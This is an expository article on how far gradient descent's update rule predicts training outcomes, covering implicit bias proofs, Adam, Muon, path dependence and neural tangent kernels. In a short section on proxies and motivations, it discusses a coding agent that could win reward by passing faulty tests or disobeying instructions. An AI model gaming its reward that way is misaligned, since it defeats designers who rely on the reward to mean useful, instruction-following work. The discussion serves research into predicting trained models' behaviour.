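# What outcomes of gradient descent can be predicted from its update rule

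## What the update rule says and what there is to predict

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for any input. Training usually starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of training data. Engineers know the exact formula for each change, but people disagree about how much it helps predict how well the finished network will do its task, how it will treat inputs unlike its training data, and whether it will have acquired anything worth calling a goal.

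*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of analyzing training to complexity rather than opacity. An experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a run, but the parts interact nonlinearly and in very many dimensions.

### One step at a time

Write θ for the full list of weights and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss rises if that weight increases slightly while the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope:

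θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps, and the learning rate η scales their size. After each step, the computer recalculates the slopes at the new position. The update uses only these local slopes, so it doesn't depend on what the loss looks like further away.

For a single weight θ with loss (θ − 3)², the slope is 2(θ − 3). Starting from 0 with learning rate η = 0.1, the slope is −6 and the weight moves to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8 and the weight moves to 1.08. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. With η = 1 the weight jumps between 0 and 6 forever, and with any larger η it moves farther from 3 at every step. So even here, the weight converges to the minimum only for some learning rates. If the loss has several minima, the outcome also depends on the starting point, as DS100's *gradient descent*, a set of university course notes, illustrates with a different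 starting guess.

Practitioners rarely run exactly this formula. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small random sample of the data, a batch, which makes steps cheaper and noisier. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying average of recent ones, so that consistent slopes build up and alternating ones cancel. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, keeps that average and divides it, weight by weight, by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. With g for the current gradient:

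m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, which average over roughly the last ten gradients and the last thousand squared gradients. More than a decade later, *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still describes Adam as one of the most commonly used optimisers of its kind.

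Multiplying the loss by 100 makes the next step of plain gradient descent 100 times as long but leaves Adam's unchanged (ignoring ε), because the factor cancels. Kingma and Ba also show that η roughly caps how far Adam can move any weight in one step. Their convergence proof covers only convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, for which Kingma and Ba relied on experiments.

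### What has to go in before a prediction comes out

The formula alone isn't enough to predict anything. The training data, the architecture (how the weights combine to turn an input into an output) and the loss determine the surface on which training moves. The starting weights, the learning rate and the stopping time determine the route across that surface and how far along it the run gets. SGD adds the batch size and the order of the data, and Adam adds its averaging constants. Together, these make up the training recipe. Its random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the data order, are generated from a single number called the seed.

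The outcome can depend on when training stops. DS100 gives two common rules: stop after a fixed number of updates, or stop once an update barely changes anything. Much of the theory instead describes training that never stops, which can lead to a different solution. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes simple networks for which the favoured solution at a small fixed loss depends on the scale of the starting weights, though this dependence disappears in the limit of endless training.

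The full training recipe, including the random seed, determines the final weights, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The outcome is therefore predictable in the trivial sense that anyone with the recipe can run the training and see the result. The disputes are about what someone can predict without running it, or from only part of the recipe.

### Four things one might predict

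The final loss is the least ambitious outcome to predict, and there are theorems about it. Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent from random starting weights brings the training loss (squared error) of a two-layer network to zero, provided the hidden layer is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel. The proof works because every hidden unit's weights stay close to their starting values in such a wide network. The result covers only the training examples.

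The network's answers on new inputs of the same kind as the training data are harder to predict. Researchers measure these with a held-out test set. Vardi notes that when weights far outnumber examples, most solutions that fit the training data do badly on new examples, yet gradient-based training seems to tend towards those that do well. A training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss is usually called implicit bias. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) reserves the term for a tendency towards solutions that generalise well. The wider sense is more useful for prediction, since a method could also tend towards solutions that generalise badly.

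Another outcome is off-distribution behaviour, which is what the model does on inputs unlike its training examples. An ordinary test set cannot measure this, because its examples come from the same source as the training data.

The last things to predict are internal mechanisms and goals. They are worth predicting because, according to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, very similar behaviour in training can correspond to radically different behaviour in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define a motivation as a pattern of computation that favours actions it expects to lead to some outcome X. This definition describes inputs and outputs, and does not assume that the network contains a separate part corresponding to the motivation. A goal in this sense is largely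 a compact summary of off-distribution behaviour. Mechanisms involve more than input-output behaviour. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that two different sets of weights can give identical outputs on every input and still respond differently to fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset).

### Why equal loss leaves the solution open

Fitting a training example exactly requires the weights to satisfy one equation, which sets the network's output for that input equal to its target. With n weights and d examples there are d equations in n unknowns, so if n is larger than d, some freedom should remain in the choice of weights. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves this for networks built from smooth functions. If such a network has zero-loss solutions, they form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, after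 at most an arbitrarily small change to the data. The paper also proves that solutions exist for one family of networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. With a million weights and ten thousand examples, the weights could then move away from any solution in 990,000 independent directions without raising the loss.

Models with zero training loss can differ on other inputs, depending on the optimizer and the starting weights. Suppose the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained with squared error and small steps on one example, with input (1, 2) and target 3. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 have zero loss. Plain gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.6, 1.2) because the gradient always lies along (1, 2). Adam from the same start ends at (1, 1) because it rescales both components of the gradient to the same size and so moves both weights equally. Plain gradient descent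 from (1, 0) ends at (1.4, 0.8). All three models output 6 on the input (2, 4), which is twice the training input, but on (1, 0) they output 0.6, 1 and 1.4.

All of these models minimise the loss, so that fact alone can't predict which one gradient descent will reach. The update rule and the starting point together determine it exactly. This is somewhat encouraging for predicting outcomes from the rule, but the example is a linear model with only two weights.

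In a large network, the count n − d also overstates how much the solutions can differ, because many of those directions change the weights without changing any output. For example, in a network with the common ReLU activation, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output the same. Showing that equal loss allows different behaviour therefore requires measuring behaviour. Reizinger and colleagues did this with a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, trained on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The researchers gave the model prompts that already broke the order rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still balanced the counts. It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds. Two further models, one given an extra training signal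 from helpful examples and the other from poisoned ones, reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the counts at very different rates.

This goes further than counting equations, because prompts like "abaa" have probability zero in the data, so no amount of ordinary data would make the loss sensitive to how a model completes them. Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for prompts that are merely very rare. In the experiment, the two comparison models needed extra training signals to come out differently. It therefore shows that solutions with equal loss and different behaviour exist and that some training process finds them, but not how much ordinary training runs vary in which of these solutions they reach.

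*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations.

### Two senses of "proxy"

A proxy matches the intended target during training but can differ from it later. The term covers two gaps, and people often switch from one to the other when they argue about trained models.

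One gap is between what the designers want and what they measure. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. The designers use this reward as a proxy for useful code that follows instructions. If some tests are wrong, or if disobeying an instruction earns more reward, an agent that gets the highest possible reward won't do what its designers want.

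The other gap is between the measured objective and the rule the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn markings around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the label well in the training images, but it would not do so in a clinic where the network helped make the diagnosis.

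Someone who knew the data well could have predicted that the model would rely on the ink markings, because they carried information that the picture of the lesion might lack, so using them lowered the loss. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from those in which the intended rule and a proxy fit the data equally well. In those cases, the loss gives no reason to expect one over the other, so any prediction has to come from another part of the training recipe.

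### Path dependence

If the loss does not determine the outcome, the course of training might. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can significantly alter how the final model generalises, and what the network learns early affects what it can learn later, so predicting the result requires reasoning about the order in which it learns things. When path dependence is low, training runs produce similar models regardless of that order, and later structures often replace earlier ones. It may then be possible to predict which solution training will reach from the solution's static properties, such as its simplicity.

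Hebbar and Hubinger break the idea into eight questions that experiments could answer. Three of them matter most for prediction:

| Measurement | If path dependence is high | If it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Train several times with different seeds | Finished models differ | Finished models agree |
| Inspect the model halfway through | Its properties mostly persist to the end | Late changes often overturn them |
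| Intervene early, for example with a few special examples | The effect lasts | The effect washes out |

The remaining questions are what effect small changes in setup have, whether models fall into distinct clusters and stay in them, whether early circuits survive, and whether the bias has a closed form. The two authors say they group all these properties on a hunch, "without proof", that they vary together. They also point out that a single scale assumes that consistency between runs falls as consistency over time rises, which may be false. A process in which every run settled early into the same final form would have both kinds of consistency and so would not fit on the scale.

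Commenters under the post disagreed about what would count as evidence. One expected basically no path dependence in most current architectures, since results replicate so well. Another replied with the example of a small two-layer network that was trained with a penalty on its weights for about 100 steps and then without it. At least 5,000 steps later, its decision boundary still differed from that of a network that never had the penalty. The two largely agreed that random starts may nearly all lead to one outcome while a deliberate nudge leads to another, but they disagreed about whether to call that path dependence. A third commenter suggested that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for specific representations and behaviours. If so, the degree of path dependence depends on which of the four things one is trying to predict.

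### The dispute

Broadly, people reason about trained models from four starting points. Some start from the objective and infer that a system selected for high reward will come to pursue reward, or something close to it. Others start from the update and argue that reward only strengthens the computations that preceded it, so the trained model is a collection of habits tied to particular contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris consider more of the training process. They ask which motivations would lead to behaviour that training reinforces, and weigh these by what they call implicit priors, such as the influence of earlier training on human text or a preference for simpler solutions. They add that current models probably miss some ways of cheating that would be rewarded, because they never tried them during training. Others argue from human evolution, in which selection for inclusive fitness (an organism's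 effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and those of relatives) produced creatures that mostly want other things.

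## Proofs about which solution gradient descent reaches

When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, we can sometimes prove which one an update rule will reach. Most of these proofs are about models much simpler than a language model, but they show which parts of the training recipe a prediction depends on.

If the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is again trained on the single input (1, 2), but now with target 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 have zero loss. The table compares gradient descent from two starting points with sign descent. Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves both weights by the same amount in each step. Here its steps shrink as the error does.

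| Update rule | Start | End | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 | 6 |
| Sign descent | (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 1.67 | 1.67 |

### The solution nearest the start

With squared error, the gradient is again always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights along a line parallel to that input. The line through the starting point (0, 0) meets the zero-loss solutions at (1, 2), and the line through (3, 0) meets them at (3.4, 0.8).

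The same reasoning works with many examples. The gradient is then a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by some number, so the total movement of the weights is also such a sum. Any two zero-loss solutions differ by a vector v that is perpendicular to every training input, because adding v changes none of the training outputs. If gradient descent starts at w₀ and ends at w*, its total movement w* − w₀ is therefore perpendicular to v, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance from the start to any other solution w* + v:

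‖w* + v − w₀‖² = ‖w* − w₀‖² + ‖v‖²

So gradient descent ends at the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) notes that this holds for any learning rate at which training converges, for SGD, and for momentum if the weights start at zero.

The argument also predicts some off-distribution behaviour. The input (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), so gradient descent never changes the model's output on it, which stays at 0 from the first starting point and at 6 from the second. Sign descent changes the output from 0 to 1.67 because it can move the weights in directions that the training inputs don't span.

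This result requires a model that is linear in its weights, data that the model can fit exactly, and a loss with a finite minimum. In a neural network, the gradient for each example depends on both the current weights and the input, so the possible update directions change from step to step.

### The widest margin

Classifiers usually use a loss that keeps falling without ever reaching zero. An example is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which falls as z grows. Here z is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, and the sign of the output gives the predicted class. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly, then scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever. Their direction can still converge, and in a linear model the direction determines every predicted class.

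Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what that direction is. For a linear model on separable data, with a small enough constant learning rate and any starting weights,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which z is at least 1 on every training example, and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ gives the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. The support vector machine is designed to find this boundary, but gradient descent approaches it even though the loss contains no term for the margin.

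The proof uses the fact that, once z is large, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e⁻ᶻ. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient, because the contributions of all other examples shrink exponentially faster. Each update then adds positive multiples of these closest examples, called support vectors, and the sum of these updates eventually outweighs the starting weights. The limiting direction is therefore a positive combination of support vectors, the condition that characterises the maximum-margin separator. The full proof also has to show that a limiting direction exists.

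Unlike with squared error, the starting weights don't affect the limiting direction, but their influence fades very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that for almost all datasets, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the direction error that remains after a million steps therefore takes about a trillion steps.

Suppose that, in the two-weight model, (1, 2) belongs to the positive class and the loss is e⁻ᶻ. In line with the theorem, gradient descent then tends towards the direction (1, 2) from any start, and weights in that direction classify the input (3, −2) as negative. But a run that starts from (3, 0) classifies it as positive until the weights pass (12, 18). By then the loss is about 10⁻²¹, and with a learning rate of 1 the run has taken about 10²⁰ steps, far more than anyone would train for.

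Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. This could be because, as in the linear theory, growing weights make the model more confident in its remaining mistakes even as the boundary improves. But the theorem doesn't cover this network. It extends exactly to a deep ReLU network only if training changes a single layer, the training loss goes to zero and the units eventually stop switching on and off.

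### How the loss function changes the direction

The proof relies on contributions that shrink exponentially. In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) studied other losses. They compared gradient descent with a procedure that finds the lowest-loss weights within a length limit, then gradually raises the limit. For linear models and a convex, strictly decreasing loss whose minimum lies at infinity, they proved that if either method approaches a direction, the other approaches the same one. So the direction gradient descent approaches can be worked out without following its steps.

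If the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, the shared direction is the maximum-margin one. The shared direction may not maximize the margin if the loss falls like 1/zᵇ, because the contributions of a near example and a far one keep a fixed ratio as the weights grow. A large cluster far from the boundary can therefore outweigh a few examples close to it. Ji and colleagues constructed datasets of n examples on which the best possible margin stays constant while the margin that gradient descent reaches shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(b+1)). For b = 1, using 100 times as many examples reduces the margin to a tenth. They also constructed a loss that alternates between the two kinds of tail, for which the direction of the weights never converges.

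Their analysis also covers data that a linear model cannot fully separate. In the directions spanned by the inseparable examples, the loss has a single finite minimum. The weights converge to it from any starting point, so implicit bias does not affect the solution there.

### Other ways of measuring a step

Sign descent from (0, 0) ended at (5/3, 5/3), which is slightly farther from the start than (1, 2) in Euclidean distance, but is the zero-loss solution whose largest weight is smallest. Gradient descent and sign descent are both forms of steepest descent, which lowers the loss as fast as possible for a step of a given length. Gradient descent uses Euclidean length, while sign descent measures length by the largest change in any one weight, known as the max norm. Coordinate descent measures length by adding up the sizes of the changes, so it typically changes one weight at a time.

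This suggests that each method reaches the solution nearest its starting point, with distance measured in the method's own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues show that this is not always true for squared error. In an example with three weights and two training inputs, steepest descent under another norm reached different solutions at different learning rates, and it missed the nearest solution even as the learning rate approached zero. Sign descent reaches the nearest solution in the two-weight example because, with one training input, the signs of the slopes never change on the way there.

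Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, for classification with the exponential loss on separable data, steepest descent under any norm converges to the maximum margin as measured by that norm, from any start, provided the steps are small enough. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), labelled positive. The weights tend towards the direction (1, 1) under sign descent and (1, 2) under gradient descent, so sign descent eventually classifies (3, −2) as positive and gradient descent classifies it as negative. Both classify the training example correctly, and someone who knew the data, loss and norm could predict that they would disagree on (3, −2).

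Methods that adapt to past gradients are harder to predict. AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of all its past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay finite on separable data under the exponential loss, if the learning rate and starting conditions are within certain bounds. Early gradients therefore never become negligible, and the limiting direction can depend on the starting weights and the learning rate.

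### Homogeneous networks

Some of this theory carries over to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by cᵏ, for some fixed k. ReLU networks with k layers are homogeneous if their units have no bias terms (constants added to their inputs).

Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe (2025), in *Flavors of Margin*, build on a theorem by Lyu and Li about gradient descent on these networks. Once training has classified every example correctly, any direction on which the weights settle satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem:

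minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to z ≥ 1 on every training example

These are first-order conditions, like requiring that a curve be flat at its minimum. Only the maximum-margin solution satisfies them for a linear model, but many solutions may satisfy them for a deep network. Tsilivis and colleagues cite cases in which such a solution isn't even locally optimal. So the theorem rules out many outcomes but doesn't identify the one a run will reach.

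It also describes weights rather than behaviour. Soudry and colleagues point out that it is generally unclear which functions a bias toward short weight vectors favours.

Tsilivis and colleagues extended the analysis to steepest descent under any norm, in the limit of infinitely small steps. They proved that a smoothed version of the margin, −log(loss)/‖θ‖ᵏ, never decreases once the exponential loss has fallen below 1. They also proved that the KKT conditions hold in the limit of infinite training time for norms whose square is a smooth function. The square of the max norm is not smooth, so they could prove only a weaker version of the conditions for sign descent, the closest of these methods to Adam.

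A larger margin does not guarantee better answers on new inputs. In one experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues generated labels with a small, sparse network and trained wider networks to reproduce them. Coordinate descent, whose bias suits this task, produced more runs with good test accuracy than the other methods. But switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent just after the network had fitted the training data brought only marginal gains. Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from earlier in training, before the theorem applies.

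### The scale of the starting weights

The overall size of a network's starting weights can also affect which solution it reaches, even if its starting outputs are the same. Woodworth and colleagues studied this effect in a diagonal linear network, where each weight wᵢ is replaced by uᵢ² − vᵢ² and training adjusts uᵢ and vᵢ instead. If every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, every wᵢ starts at zero, whatever α is.

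With squared error, one training input x and very small steps, gradient descent multiplies each u and v by a growing or shrinking factor. Solving the resulting equations gives

wᵢ = 2α² sinh(s xᵢ)

where sinh(a) = (eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ)/2, and training changes the single number s until the model fits the example. For the input (1, 2) and target 5, the result depends on α as follows:

| Starting scale α | Final (w₁, w₂) | Output on (1, 0) |
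|---|---|---|
| Very large | (1, 2) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| Approaching 0 | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

When α is large, u and v need to change by only a small proportion. sinh is nearly linear over that range, so the result is the same as for ordinary gradient descent on w. When α is small, u and v have to grow by a large factor, and exponential growth magnifies the advantage of w₂, which has the steeper slope. The model then approaches the zero-loss solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which here gives the first input zero weight.

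Gradient descent behaves in a related way on products of matrices, which are two-layer networks without nonlinear units. Gunasekar and colleagues describe a conjecture that gradient descent on squared error finds the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values, a measure that favours simple, low-rank matrices. The conjecture requires infinitesimally small starting weights and steps, and later work proved it under an additional assumption about the data. In practice, training that starts very close to zero hardly moves at first, because the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero. For the exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues obtained a result that doesn't depend on the size of the starting weights, but they had to assume that the weights and the gradients each settle into a fixed direction.

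### Adam

Theorems about Adam disagree, partly because they treat the small constant ε in its denominator differently. As Gronich and Vardi (2026) recount in *Watch Your Step*, analyses that keep ε find that Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent and favours a large Euclidean margin. As the gradients shrink towards zero, ε comes to dominate the denominator, so Adam divides every gradient by the same constant. Other analyses drop ε, reasoning that it stays negligible for most of training, and find that Adam favours a large max-norm margin, as sign descent does. The max-norm results first covered linear models. An earlier paper by Gronich and Vardi, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), extended them to smooth homogeneous networks with a decaying learning rate.

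In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi show that the answer without ε also depends on how quickly the learning rate decays. For a learning rate proportional to tᵃ and a homogeneous network with k layers, they distinguish three cases:

| Learning rate | Margin that Adam favours |
|---|---|
| Fast decay: a < 1/k − 1 | Max-norm |
| Moderate decay: a from 1/k − 1 to 1/k − 1/2 | Max-norm, if the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries |
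| Slow decay or constant: a > 1/k − 1/2 | Euclidean, with a different importance for each weight that depends on the run |

For three layers, the boundaries are at a = −0.67 and a = −0.17. A constant learning rate means a = 0, which falls in the last row for any network with more than two layers.

This happens because Adam's running average of squared gradients can shrink by no more than a factor of β₂ at each step. In the last case, the squared gradients shrink slightly faster than this, so large early gradients never drop out of the average. The relative sizes of the averages for different weights become fixed. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a separate learning rate for each weight, and those rates depend on what happened early in the run.

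Gronich and Vardi prove that no non-constant convex measure of the weights, such as a squared norm, can describe which solutions Adam reaches across all such runs of a deep linear network. For a network with one unit per layer, they also construct datasets of two examples on which changing only the starting weights moves the final direction continuously across a whole region. In Soudry and colleagues' result for gradient descent, by contrast, the final direction does not depend on the starting weights.

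The loss is much easier to predict. Except under fast decay or exactly at its boundary, the loss eventually shrinks by a factor of e about every 2/(−ln β₂) steps, whatever the learning-rate schedule. For β₂ = 0.999, that is roughly 2,000 steps. So we can sometimes forecast the loss accurately without knowing which solution the run is approaching.

Gronich and Vardi tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 handwritten digits as odd or even. They set ε to zero and trained until the loss reached 10⁻²⁰. Late in training, the loss fell at close to the predicted rate. The max-norm margin was largest when the learning rate decayed fast and smallest when it was constant or nearly so. In a second experiment, with ε at its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the max-norm margins kept this order to the end of training, although the Euclidean margin rose late in the runs. When Tsilivis and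 colleagues trained two-layer networks with Adam, the max-norm margin also grew first, and the Euclidean margin began to grow only once the loss was below about 10⁻⁷. The theorem that best describes a run may therefore depend on when the run stops.

These theorems leave out much of ordinary training. They treat Adam as a continuous process that always uses the full dataset, and they assume that the loss approaches zero.

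### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser used to train large language models. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix and aims to make each update equally strong in every direction the gradient matrix contains, by setting that matrix's non-zero singular values to 1. This corresponds to steepest descent under the spectral norm, which measures a matrix by its largest singular value. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025), by Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, proves that an idealised Muon reaches the maximum margin under this norm in linear classification.

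In practice, Muon approximates this operation by dividing the gradient matrix by its size plus a small constant ε and then applying a polynomial five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this version reaches the same maximum-margin direction as plain gradient descent. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, so the first step almost amounts to dividing by ε alone. The polynomial is nearly linear for such small inputs, so the whole update approaches a constant multiple of the gradient. The paper also shows that the weights stay within a bounded distance of those from a matching run of gradient descent, while both grow without limit.

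Removing ε doesn't necessarily restore the ideal behaviour. Wu and colleagues show this with a single training example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent leads to weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and idealised Muon leads to equal weights. Muon with the usual polynomial and no ε makes the first weight between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second, which matches neither. With a different polynomial, they could recover the spectral result by slowly increasing the number of repetitions during training.

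The proof for practical Muon covers linear models trained on the full dataset. For the logistic loss, it also requires a learning rate below about 10⁻⁹ with the default ε and an input of length 1. The condition for the exponential loss is much milder. In language models, the loss cannot approach zero when the same words have several continuations in the training text, so the gradient may never become small enough compared with ε for Muon to turn into gradient descent.

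## Theories of the training path compared with measured runs

Most of those theorems describe the limit that training would approach if it ran forever. Other theories predict what happens during training, such as which parts of a task a network learns first, and researchers can check these predictions against runs of ordinary length.

### The order in which a linear network learns

A deep linear network is a neural network without nonlinear units, so it multiplies its input by one matrix after another. It can compute only linear functions, but its training is not linear because its output depends on products of weights. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training equations for such a network with one hidden layer, squared error and very small steps.

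They first split the task into components. Each component pairs an input pattern with the output pattern that tends to accompany it, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together. The patterns are the singular vectors of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs, and the strengths are its singular values. If a is the size of the weights that carry the input pattern into the hidden layer, and b is the size of those that carry it on to the output, then the network has learned the component once the product u = ab equals s.

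Under conditions described below, each component trains as if it were alone, with loss ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate ηb(s − ab) and b at the rate ηa(s − ab). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product follows

du/dt = 2ηu(s − u)

While u is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2ηs. The growth slows as u approaches s, so the learning curve is S-shaped, with a long plateau before a quick rise. The time from a starting value u₀ to half of s is

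t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2ηs)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to s, and the network learns a component four times as strong in about a quarter of the time. With η = 0.001 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶, a component of strength 4 reaches its halfway point after about 1,900 steps and a component of strength 1 after about 6,900. At step 1,900, the weaker component is still below 0.01% of its final size. The same exponential growth caused the bias of the diagonal linear network in the previous section.

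The solution is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and if the starting weights line up with the components so that the components don't interfere with each other. Real starting weights are random, so Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations that started from small random weights. The task had 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The formula matched both a linear network and one with nonlinear (tanh) units reasonably well, although interference and nonlinearity delayed learning somewhat. They warn that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

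The theory also predicts that a linear network whose hidden layer is too narrow to represent the whole task will learn only the strongest components. With ten hidden units, it ends up with the ten strongest. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which nonlinear networks also tended to learn simpler functions first. The rough order of learning seems to carry over to nonlinear networks better than the exact timing does.

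### Lazy and rich training

Training also becomes solvable if the network's output is close to a linear function of its weights near their starting values θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output on input x changes with each weight. The output can still be a complicated function of x. Suppose that the output on a training example x′ is too low by e, and gradient descent takes one step on the loss ½e². The weights move by ηe∇f(x′; θ₀), so the output on any other input x changes by ηe K(x, x′), where

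K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input affects the output on another. For the two-weight linear model, it is the dot product of the inputs.

If the weights move so little that the kernel K stays constant, training is linear regression with the gradients of the network's output in place of the inputs. Gradient descent with squared error then ends at the zero-loss solution nearest the starting weights, and the kernel, the starting outputs and the training data determine the network's output on every new input. According to Simon and colleagues, this theory accurately predicts the average test error of linearised networks when it accounts for the structure of the data.

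Very wide networks with standard starting weights stay close to linear in their weights during training. Each weight barely changes, but the small changes add up to a large change in the output. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Du and colleagues' proof that training loss reaches zero also relied on the weights barely changing. There is recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear too.

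The hidden units of a lazy network respond to each input almost exactly as they did at the random start, so the network doesn't learn features. Ordinary networks adapt their hidden units to the data, which is called rich training. This can let them learn from fewer examples, so the linearised theory often overestimates how much data they need.

Changing only the multiplier on a network's output can switch training between the two regimes. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to match the output of a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden weights grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, but the loss still fell because tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data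 when the multiplier is large.

Work on the rich regime also produced the maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for rescaling the starting weights and learning rate with width so that features keep changing however wide the network is. In Transformers trained under these rules, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant as width increased, whereas under standard rules it fell. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and predict that it will also work well on a wider one. The theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why this works so well at practical widths.

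### The edge of stability

The calculations above treat training as a smooth path, which is reasonable only if the steps are small relative to the curvature of the loss. For one weight x with loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.1 and S = 15, the factor is −0.5, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks in magnitude. With S = 25, the factor is −1.5, and the magnitude grows without limit. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at S = 2/η = 20.

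The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. In 2021, a team led by Jeremy Cohen reported that the sharpness usually doesn't stay below 2/η during gradient descent, where η is the learning rate. This contradicts the explanation suggested by standard theory, that gradient descent works because the sharpness stays below that limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, in which an image-classifying Transformer trained with η = 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness rose to 200 by about step 2,900. The weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness dropped below 200, the swings died down and the loss fell again, whereas on a quadratic loss the run would have diverged. For the rest of the run,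 the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell unevenly, a regime known as the edge of stability.

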